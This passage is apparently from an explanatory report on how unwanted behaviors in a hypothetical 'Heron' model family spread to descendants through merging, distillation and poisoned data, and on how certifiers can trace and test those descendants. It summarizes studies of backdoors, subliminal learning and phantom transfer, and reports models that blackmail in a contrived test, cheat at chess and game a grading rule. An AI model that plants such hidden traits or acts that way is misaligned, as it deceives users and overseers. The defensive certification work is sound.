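The first row matters most for a family like the Herons. Merging dilutes the changes made to each parent after the common ancestor, but a behavior inherited from that ancestor passes through at full strength. Merging can also dilute the repair, as in the third row.

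Real behaviors depend on many weights, and nobody can read off a threshold like this one. But the measurements fit the general picture fairly well.

### What merging studies measured

*Emergent misalignment* is a tendency to give harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about just one. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged misaligned adapters, some trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice. When both adapters in a merge were misaligned, the result kept 83–96% of the misalignment that a weighted average of the two would predict. When a misaligned adapter was mixed equally with a harmless one, about 1% of the misaligned adapter's original misalignment remained. Halving the misaligned adapter's contribution removed nearly all of the behavior instead of half, which is why the example above uses a threshold.

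The narrow behavior persisted more after mixing than the broad one. When a harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, one Qwen model kept 10% of its general misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. A tester who checked only for general misalignment, because it is more alarming, could pass a model that still gives patients dangerous advice.

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, and the misalignment came from those adapters, not from the model underneath. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) provides evidence about traits of the ancestor itself. It tested 70 merged descendants of Llama-3-8B that people had made and published on Hugging Face, and 64 of them still gave Llama-3-8B's characteristic responses. The researchers chose these harmless quirks because they identify the model well, so other traits may survive less often.

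Merging can also remove a behavior by diluting it, and *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes it as a way to clean a model without retraining. However, it works unevenly. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of image-generating models in equal parts, with a planted behavior in one or both. No trace of the behavior remained in 10 of 14 cases. In three of the other four, the merged model produced the planted image in 48–100% of triggered attempts. All three involved a behavior designed to survive merging.

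Merging can strengthen a behavior too. Pawlak and colleagues isolated the weight changes behind planted behaviors in image classifiers. When they added larger multiples of these changes to a clean model, the behavior became much more frequent while accuracy on ordinary images held up. Adding the changes from a second planted behavior often reinforced the first.

A merged model can have the unwanted behavior even when neither parent appears to have it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, deliberately built models that behaved safely alone but answered harmful requests containing a trigger once they were merged with other models from the same base. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a certifier still has to test the merged models themselves, even when their parents seem safe.

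### Which descendants to test first

Suppose Heron's developer has repaired only Heron-Law. The models most likely to have the unwanted behavior are those whose makers changed Heron's weights least: Heron-Law-4bit, Heron-Nurse and Heron-Mix. None of them includes the repair, and anyone who removes Heron-Nurse's adapter recovers the original Heron. A certifier should presume that all three have the behavior and test them first.

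The next models to test are those fine-tuned on unrelated data. Some will have lost the behavior, but the evidence is too mixed to say which, and a few may show it more often than their parent did. Even if one shows no sign of the behavior in testing, its descendants still need tests, since further training can bring the behavior back. For merges that include a repaired model, the certifier should find out what share of each merge comes from that model and test those with the smallest share first.

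Models whose makers trained them on many correct examples of the relevant task can be checked last. For the Herons, that would mean a version fine-tuned on safe database code. In *suppression hierarchy*, fine-tuning on correct answers to the same kind of hinted questions reduced the habit by 83% on average, to about the rate in models that had never learned it. That fine-tuning targeted a precisely known problem, which the makers of a derived model may not have known about, so these models should still be checked.

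Testing the most likely carriers first should find models with the behavior quickly, but it won't always limit the damage best, because quantized copies are among the most likely carriers and other models are seldom derived from them. In the granite-3.1 tree, a certifier should test the two fine-tuned models from which all later generations derive before testing any of the quantized copies.

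## How the behavior passes through training on another model's outputs

Finch inherited no weights, so if it writes unsafe database queries, the habit probably came from the Heron-Law answers in its training data.

Students can acquire a teacher's behavior by copying visible examples of it, but also from data that contains none. If Finch copied unsafe queries from some of the answers, the developer could have prevented the problem by deleting those answers before training. Researchers have described two ways students acquire a behavior without visible examples. In *subliminal learning*, the data carries a hidden signal that works mainly on students that started from the same model as the teacher. In *phantom transfer*, harmless-looking data also affects students from unrelated model families.

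Two experiments help tell these mechanisms apart. One deletes the visible examples before training, and the other uses a student that started from an unrelated model.

| Mechanism | Visible examples deleted | Student from an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying visible examples | Mostly stops | Still passes |
| Subliminal learning | Still passes | Fails, or passes weakly |
| Phantom transfer | Still passes | Still passes |

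### Copying what the data shows

A student can copy a behavior only if the teacher displays it while writing the training data. This protects students from many *backdoors*, behaviors deliberately tied to a trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions in which the triggers hardly ever occur. With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of test requests, but no student exceeded 6%.

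That protection fails if the trigger consists of common words. De Muri and colleagues also built backdoors that activate only when several common words appear together. The full trigger was rare in the distillation data, so the teacher's answers looked normal. But each word alone slightly raised the probability that the teacher gave to harmful text, and the students were trained to match those probabilities. Some students gave harmful answers to about 60% of requests with the full trigger.

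*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in image classifiers. Artificial triggers, such as a patch added to a photograph, worked at least 96% of the time in the teachers and at most 1% in the students. Triggers based on patterns that already occur in photographs still worked 95–99% of the time in the students. So distillation may remove one backdoor and preserve another, depending on what the training data contains.

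The unsafe queries in the Heron example need no special trigger. Heron-Law writes them whenever somebody asks for the relevant kind of code, so any collection that includes its answers to such requests would probably contain visible examples.

### A backdoor that may not need the teacher

The prompts in a distillation dataset can contain a trigger too, for example if the developer collected them from a public website. It is then unclear whether the student gets the backdoor from the teacher or directly from the data.

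In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers to refuse ordinary requests that contained a rare two-letter string. Then they distilled each teacher into a smaller student model of the same family on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. For comparison, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using a fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 prompts with the string and human-written answers for the rest.

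The team measured *selectivity*, which is the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings. A selectivity of 1 means that the model always refuses on the trigger and never on the other strings. These are the averages when the string came at the end of the prompt:

| Family | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
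| Qwen | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion weights, needed a teacher. If Finch had learned a backdoor this way, repairing Heron-Law and distilling it again on the same prompts might not help, because the prompts would be part of the cause. If the dataset also included the refusals, a model with no connection to the Herons could learn the same backdoor from it.

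Qwen students trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities reached a selectivity of 0.398, compared with 0.013 for those trained without a teacher. Oddly, the whole difference came from the 2,850 clean answers, since the refusals were identical in both datasets. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a related model's prose is easier for a small model to imitate than human prose, which leaves more capacity for learning the few examples with the trigger.

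The table also shows that a student's backdoor can differ from its teacher's. The Qwen teachers refused after nearly any two-letter string, while their students refused after 95% of triggers and 44% of the other strings. When the team instead put the trigger at random positions in the training prompts, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The Gemma students were less selective partly because they refused after more of the other strings.

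Test results also depend on where the trigger appears in the prompt. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt also responded to it in the middle in 44–89% of cases, depending on the training run. Their students refused at least 85% of the time when the trigger came at the end, but responded to it in the middle in only 10–14% of cases. A tester who tried only the middle could wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor. A certifier should therefore treat the parent's trigger as a first guess at the student's, and vary both its form and its position.

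When none of the prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was practically zero in every family. This agrees with De Muri and colleagues' results for rare triggers.

### Hidden signals in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only completions that fit a strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on them. The student named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before, although its training data contained no words about animals. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt did not show this increase.

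The team got similar results with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or step-by-step solutions to math problems. Teachers could also pass on a general tendency to give harmful answers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used to inspect the data could reliably find the trait in it. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

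Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. In simplified form, suppose that the student has the original weights and that a small change *d* to those weights produced the teacher. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

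*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is the learning rate. Whether this moves the student toward the teacher depends on the dot product of *s* and *d*, which is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction:

*d* · *s* = *η* ‖*Jd*‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative for any input. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, including the changes that made the teacher favor owls. If the student started from different weights, it has a different *J*, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the right-hand side is no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative.

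The theorem covers only one small training step. It also concerns the teacher's weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait.

The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, transfer depended mostly on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training stopped most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under a biased teacher than under a neutral one. In an average sequence, five tokens accounted for about 70% of the total difference. But to find those tokens, an inspector would need to know which bias to look for and have a model that can reproduce it.

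### More serious traits, and less closely related models

A preference for owls is very different from a security flaw, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they tested were simple. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teachers' number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names or no names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

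These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the one token the teacher chose. When a student learned only from the chosen tokens, the French backdoor needed about 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best. Training on probabilities is a normal way to distill a model, and the small Apertus models learned that way. A certifier should therefore find out whether a student learned only from its teacher's text or also from the teacher's probabilities.

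Cloud and colleagues found that transfer failed between models with different starting points, such as from GPT-4.1 nano to a Qwen model. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Dubiński and colleagues also saw transfer fail between model families. They collected answers to unrelated questions from a Qwen model that was good at counting letters. A Qwen student trained on these answers got better at counting letters, but a Nemotron student did not.

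More recent evidence suggests that a shared start helps but isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models that differed in initial weights, training data, size or architecture. It measured how often a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did. With number lists, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in 19% when they differed in both initial weights and data order. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and 0.8 points for pairs that differed in both.

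The difference mostly disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Transfer then worked in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This is partly because a bear-loving teacher gave bear-related words a higher probability even when the text never mentioned bears, and the student was trained on those probabilities. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

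Tang and colleagues studied mainly animal preferences, mostly in models with 160 million weights, so their results may not hold for larger models or more serious traits. Still, a certifier can't rule out subliminal learning just because Finch started as a blank model.

A more worrying case is a repaired member of the same family. Suppose somebody repairs Heron and then fine-tunes it on contract summaries written by the unrepaired Heron-Law. Subliminal learning works best between models with nearly the same weights, as these two have, so the summaries could partly undo the repair even though they contain no code. Nobody seems to have tested this exact case.

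### Transfer between unrelated models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin, and to answer instructions from the Alpaca dataset very briefly. They deleted answers that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the subject, then had another model delete any that still seemed favorable to the subject. The remaining answers look trivial; one converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

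Students trained on the remaining answers still named the subject as a favorite far more often than students trained on clean data. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and subject, including with Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the student. None of the 11 filters and other data defenses tested stopped it consistently. In one of these defenses, a model was told exactly how the attack worked and then filtered the data. In another, a model rewrote every answer in different words.

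However, the strength of the effect varied a lot. After training on pro-Reagan data from Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers to the test questions, but Gemma 4 did so in only 6%. For Catholicism, the figures were 12% and 38%. GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data, possibly because it would not fully adopt the view.

Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. A simple explanation may be that many answers are slightly British in ways that aren't noticeable in any single answer. The best-informed filter caught, for example, a list of things people forget to buy for a party that included "bin liners". Perhaps thousands of weaker hints got through. But the follow-up post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that another method produced much more openly biased text and was less effective. The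 team says they can't identify the harmful part of the data even when they know the subject.

Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, transmitted the preference better than factual questions did. The effect also depended on the proportion of biased answers in the data, so adding enough clean answers weakened it.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

Most of the experiments so far involved traits that researchers had planted. In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal study of three traits that had arisen in normal development. Gemini models sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 ("date confusion"). In a contrived test, they sometimes blackmailed a person. They also expressed distress when users kept telling them they were wrong.

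The team took Gemini 3 Flash before its fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They kept the prompts the same and varied which model answered them. Flash showed both date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Distress hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, so it probably had a different cause.

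Next, the team looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date (about 7% of the data), and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play (about 5%). Dropping the prompts had almost no effect on either trait. Keeping the prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the trait in each case.

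The difference between deleting and replacing examples makes sense if the rest of the data carries weaker traces of the same trait. Deleting the date examples leaves the student to follow whatever the remaining Gemini answers suggest, while replacing them gives it several hundred examples of a model handling dates normally. Google DeepMind couldn't tell whether those traces are mild versions of the trait or signs of a more general Gemini personality that the student infers from the data.

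A replication outside the company used only models that anyone can download or rent. The teacher was Gemma 4, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the test, and the student was a Nemotron chat model. The teacher answered 20,000 prompts, of which 844 involved role-play.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
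| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by a Qwen model instead | 8.7% |

The replacement didn't remove the trait completely, since 8.7% is still above the rate before training, but it helped far more than deletion.

In the same replication, the developer trained a small Llama model on answers by Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects that are sensitive in China. A filter found only four China-related items among the 20,000 prompts and answers. Even with those items removed, the Llama model denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test after training, compared with 1% before. When the developer added 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model, false denials fell to about 5%. When Qwen answered those same prompts instead, false denials rose to 48%. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content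 may have carried the trait, so a filter for China alone may have been too narrow.

Blackmail didn't transfer from Gemma to a Qwen base model, which blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, or to the small Llama model, which reached 3% at most. The Llama model mostly couldn't follow the scenario, so its low score is weak evidence that it hadn't acquired the tendency. The replication left out date confusion because none of the available teachers showed it in a brief check.

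It is unclear which mechanism explains these results. Google DeepMind argues against subliminal learning as the explanation, because the teacher and student had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken that argument, though their cross-model effects with sampled text were usually small. Phantom transfer would fit, but the term names the observation more than it explains it. Whichever mechanism is responsible, if a developer reports having deleted every bad example, the certifier should ask what the student learned to do instead.

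### How clean data can strengthen a poisoned set

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data, although it usually weakens it, as it did in phantom transfer. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for users with other names or no name. With this addition, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

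Training on the original 5,000 lists for just as long had no effect, so the extra training time doesn't explain this. The likely explanation is that the first dataset is ambiguous. Every list comes from the German-speaking teacher and every prompt mentions Michael, so the data don't distinguish a hidden signal that goes with number lists in general from one that goes with Michael. The student tends to associate the signal with number lists, which never come up in conversation. The clean lists come from prompts that don't mention Michael and have no such signal, which leaves the mention of Michael as the explanation for it.

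Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model. It predicts that the student will show a fraction *L* of the teacher's trait:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and *c* represents its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger. For illustration, the team set *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and *L* rises to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3%.

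The measurements fit this pattern fairly well. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German rate stayed at 0%. The formula does not explain every result, since a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean ones.

The effect also occurred with visible examples of bad behavior. The team trained a model on answers that gamed a grading rule, each with a system prompt containing instructions to do so. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, not much above the untrained model's 4.3%. When the answers that gamed the rule made up a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the first prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt hardly changed.

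These results come from two small language models and an image classifier, with poisoned data that the researchers built themselves. But the same conditions could arise by accident. A developer might train one student on code answers from Heron-Law and on similar answers from several clean models. If Heron-Law's prompts all used a distinctive template, the student could learn to write unsafe queries only when it sees that template. A trial student trained on Heron-Law's answers alone might show no problem. The trial student should therefore train on the full mixture, and the tests should include whatever distinguishes each source, such as a prompt template.

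### What the optimizer can carry over

Training software usually keeps more than the weights. Its *optimizer*, the part that decides how to change them, also stores a running average of recent adjustments, called the *first moment*. In a simplified version, each step updates this average *m* with the newest gradient *g* (the direction in which the error grows fastest), and then changes the weights *w*:

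*m* ← *βm* + (1 − *β*)*g*

*w* ← *w* − *ηm*

The constant *β* is often 0.9, so an example from the teacher continues to influence the weights for a while after the student starts training on other data.

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested whether this memory can carry a subliminal trait. One student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, and a matched student trained on neutral numbers. Xu then copied only the first moment from the owl student into the neutral one. This did not change the neutral student's weights or outputs, but after further training on data from neither teacher, its weights and internal activity differed from those of an untouched copy. To reproduce the owl student's final behavior in full, Xu had to copy both the weights and the first moment.

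The effect of the stored influence also depended on the later data. The same influence made owl-related answers more likely, made them less likely, or hardly changed their likelihood, depending on which of three specially designed continuations followed. So a test at the hand-over can't show how the trait will develop.

This risk is probably narrow. Xu used models with about a billion weights or fewer and measured small shifts in probability over 8 or 16 further training steps. At *β* = 0.9, less than 1% of an old adjustment remains in the average after 44 steps. Most people who download a model get only its weights, so the risk applies mainly to developers who resume training from a saved checkpoint that includes the optimizer's memory. They can reset that memory first, and a certifier should test the resulting model instead of relying on a test of the checkpoint.

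### What a clean dataset shows about Finch

Suppose Finch's developer searches the training data with the published checker and finds no unsafe query. This is useful evidence against simple copying, but little evidence against the other routes. Heron-Law's answers about contracts could still pass on the habit, and so could the probabilities behind those answers if Finch learned from them. Deleting every answer that contains code would not guarantee that Finch avoids the habit, because that would also remove the good examples Finch could learn from.

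Unsafe queries in the data wouldn't prove that Finch is a carrier. Many students in these experiments learned nothing from data that seemed certain to affect them. In both cases the certifier has to test Finch itself.

The data still helps in designing that test because it shows which triggers and prompt templates Finch was trained on, where in the prompt they appeared, and which other models' answers were in the mixture. If Finch fails and its developer retrains it, the best-supported approach is to keep the coding prompts and replace Heron-Law's answers with safe ones from a model outside the family. That worked well for date confusion and fairly well for blackmail, but nobody seems to have tried it on insecure code, so the new Finch would need the same tests as the old one.

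## Finding the descendants, including those that do not name their parent

The strong claim about the Herons covers every model made from their weights or trained on their outputs, so anyone making it needs a list of those models. Some developers say which model they started from, but most don't. A certifier can find some of the undeclared descendants by testing candidates for signs of a relationship, but no public search will find the rest.

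### What developers declare

Hugging Face lets developers enter a model's parent in a labeled field, but counts of the recorded links differ widely. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, counts 3.02 million parent-child relations in a July 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million models. Laufer and colleagues, who published the snapshot, count only 191,072 fine-tuning links in it. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, found a usable parent link for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models (about 29%). Cebrian's figure may count some links more than once, so it does not show that nearly every model has a documented parent.

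Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, also report that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent. In the most recent count, from March 2026, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorDex* that 25.8% of 2,751,212 models did so. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% did not. Few of the models that don't specify a parent are likely to be source models, because, according to Lan and colleagues, 99.6% of models on the site are fine-tuned.

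When the field is empty, the parent may still be named elsewhere. Wei and colleagues also checked the configuration files of adapters, which often name the base model. The free text of a model's description page, its *model card*, may name the parent too. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program that extracted model names from cards found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, with the labeled fields removed. Developers who leave the field empty probably also write less in the card, so a certifier should expect a lower rate for their models.

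Declarations can be wrong, since users sometimes copy them from other models' pages. They can also fail to identify the parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) encountered parents given as a generic name or as a folder on the developer's own computer. That study dropped parents it could not match to a model in its collection and kept only one parent for each merged model, which makes sense for statistics. A certifier should keep the unmatched parents and every parent of a merged model. A folder name may be the only public sign of an unreleased intermediate model, and keeping only one parent for Heron-Mix would remove it from the other parent's list of children.

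Distillation is harder to trace this way. Developers can list their training datasets, so a certifier could look for models trained on a published collection of Heron-Law's answers. But disclosure is getting rarer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### What a large family looks like

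The models that Wei and colleagues could link fall into 29,362 groups. The largest has 299,490 members, 43.7% of the total, and includes GPT-2, BERT and Qwen1.5-7B, which different organizations trained separately. It is therefore many families joined by merged models, each of which connects the families of all its parents. To list Heron's descendants, a certifier should follow links only from parent to child. Otherwise one merge could bring in hundreds of thousands of models unrelated to Heron.

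The group around Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, had about 17,500 members when Horwitz and colleagues mapped it. Only 300 of them, less than 2%, had a score on a common test of truthfulness.

Most models have no recorded offspring, but Laufer and colleagues found several lines of descent that reached nearly 40 generations. About 30% of derived models have model cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A parent's card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, so the certifier will usually know least about the most distant descendants.

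Download counts can help a certifier decide where to look first. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. They paid trained annotators to record details such as derivation for 2,875 of the most popular models, which had about half of all downloads. The site's own records often lacked these details. A certifier could do the same for the most popular candidates. The accounts of organizations that quantize and repackage other people's models are also worth checking, since one account may hold several copies of Heron.

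### Comparing weights

A fine-tuned Heron should be numerically much closer to Heron than an unrelated model is. To check this, the tester needs both models' files.

Comparing every pair of models on Hugging Face would take about 3.8 trillion comparisons, which Lan and colleagues call impractical. A certifier needs fewer, because only comparisons with Heron and its known descendants matter. Lan and colleagues also developed compact summaries of each matrix, which let software estimate similarity without reading the full files. They tested their system on 2,890 randomly chosen models, but they designed it to save disk space, so their main results are about compression. They don't report how often it wrongly labels models as related.

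The model whose weights match most closely may not be the parent. When Lan and colleagues took four random matrices from one Qwen model, the best match for each came from a different model. Weight comparison is therefore better at showing that a model belongs to the family than at showing its position within it.

It cannot find Finch, which has none of Heron's weights. It also misses Heron-Nurse if the developer distributes the adapter as a separate file. Adapters are the most common kind of derived model in Wei and colleagues' data. Horwitz and colleagues point out that reordering a model's neurons changes the stored numbers without changing what the model does, so somebody could hide a copy this way.

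### Testing for independence

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose false positive rate the tester can set exactly. The test relies on language models memorizing text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If Heron's developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model could reflect the resulting order only by chance.

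The tester takes many of Heron's training examples and measures the probability *p*(*xᵢ*) that the suspect model gives to each example *xᵢ*. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions *tᵢ* in Heron's training:

*φ* = *ρ*(log *p*(*xᵢ*), *tᵢ*)

*φ* should be close to zero for an unrelated model, even one trained on the same text in a different order. The tester can calculate the *p-value*, which is the probability that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least as high as the one observed. The p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models.

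Those models all came from Pythia and OLMo, two research families with published training data. For most other models, only the developer knows the training order, so the certifier would need the developer's help. The tester also needs the suspect model's probabilities, or enough query responses to estimate them. The test can miss descendants that have changed a lot, and these results don't show whether it would detect Finch.

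### Comparing answers

A behavioral fingerprint needs only text from the suspect model, so it can work on a model inside somebody else's product. In *STEMMA*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) build one from the source model's wrong answers. They give the source 3,000 multiple-choice questions and choose 40 that it consistently and confidently gets wrong and on which an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. Then they ask the suspect these questions with the options in four orders and count how often it chooses the source's wrong answer.

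The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the original model's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model matched them on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were closer, at 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

Four older methods detected only 7–19% of the same pairs. One of them, from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, had recognized most of the merged Llama models in its own evaluation, so a detection rate from one test set can be badly wrong for another. Much of the difference probably comes from how the testers formatted their prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model prompts without a chat format, the best older method reached 81.6% and theirs reached 89.8%.

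The new method's rates come from a fairly small test set with 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false positive rate means six or seven mistakes. All the "distilled" models in the set also inherited weights from the source, unlike Finch. The method needs a suspect model that can answer multiple-choice questions, and it assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to avoid detection.

Shared training data can also make unrelated models look related. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words to which 32 models gave high probability after 250 short prompts. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their true parents. Each average covers just three pairs, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than models that are actually related.

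### Detecting distillation

Distillation tests are the only ones designed to find models like Finch, and each requires something that a certifier may not have.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that measures how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers are under the student than under an earlier version of the student. It requires the student's probabilities and access to that earlier version. In a controlled experiment, the method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 students. Without the earlier version, the same measure failed for all 12 students of two of the teachers. The students were small, each had a single teacher, and distillation was the last stage of their training. Finch started as a blank model, so it has no useful earlier version unless its developer saved one partway through training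 or released a similar model.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the student's text, but the teacher must have put a *watermark* in its answers, a hidden statistical pattern controlled by a secret key. In tests on 1,200 students that learned mathematical reasoning from one teacher, the method detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one token of context and 45% when it depended on three, at a 0.1% false positive rate. Further training on unwatermarked text weakens detection, and a developer can't add a watermark to answers that people have already collected. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026, so the method may become more useful.

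Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's answers and 50 without them, then checked which group the suspect resembled. They detected every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level, but tested only one teacher, one student base and one training procedure. They also assume that the teacher's owner has logs of the suspect developer's queries. Heron-Law's developer would have such logs only if Finch's developer had used its online service rather than a downloaded copy.

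### A thousand false relatives

Suppose a certifier runs a fingerprint test on 100,000 models unrelated to Heron and on 50 undeclared descendants. The test has a 1% false positive rate and detects 88% of true relatives.

| | Undeclared descendants | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 99,000 |
| Total | 50 | 100,000 |

Only 44 of the 1,044 flagged models, or about 4%, belong to the family. The share is this low because unrelated models outnumber the descendants 2,000 to one, not because the test is bad.

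The certifier therefore needs a second test for the flagged models. If their weights are available, comparing them with Heron's should settle many cases. If Heron's developer provides the training order, the independence test with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 should leave, on average, far less than one false relative among the 1,000. A second fingerprint test would help less, because shared training data could cause false matches in both. None of these follow-ups recovers the six descendants that the first test missed.

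Leaving the false relatives on the list would distort the certificate. If all 1,044 models passed a test for unsafe queries, the certifier could report them all as clean, even though 1,000 of those results would be irrelevant to the Herons. A false match can also harm an innocent developer, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only basis for an accusation.

### What no public search can list

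Horwitz and colleagues say that private repositories contain many more models than public ones. A hospital could fine-tune Heron-Nurse on its own records without telling anyone. Download counts give a rough idea of how many people could have done something similar, but not how many did.

A certifier can sometimes detect descendants inside closed products by querying them. Zhang and colleagues varied the system prompts and other settings of seven chat models, as a company might, and their fingerprint still detected 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. But the certifier first has to suspect that a product uses a descendant, and the provider has to allow the queries.

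A certifier could identify some deleted Herons by comparing the list of models in Laufer and colleagues' public snapshot with the current site. That would recover names and perhaps descriptions, but not weights, and people who downloaded a model before its deletion may still have it. Every descendant that the certifier can't find or test lowers the confidence they can state in a certificate.

### Warnings that stay with the original

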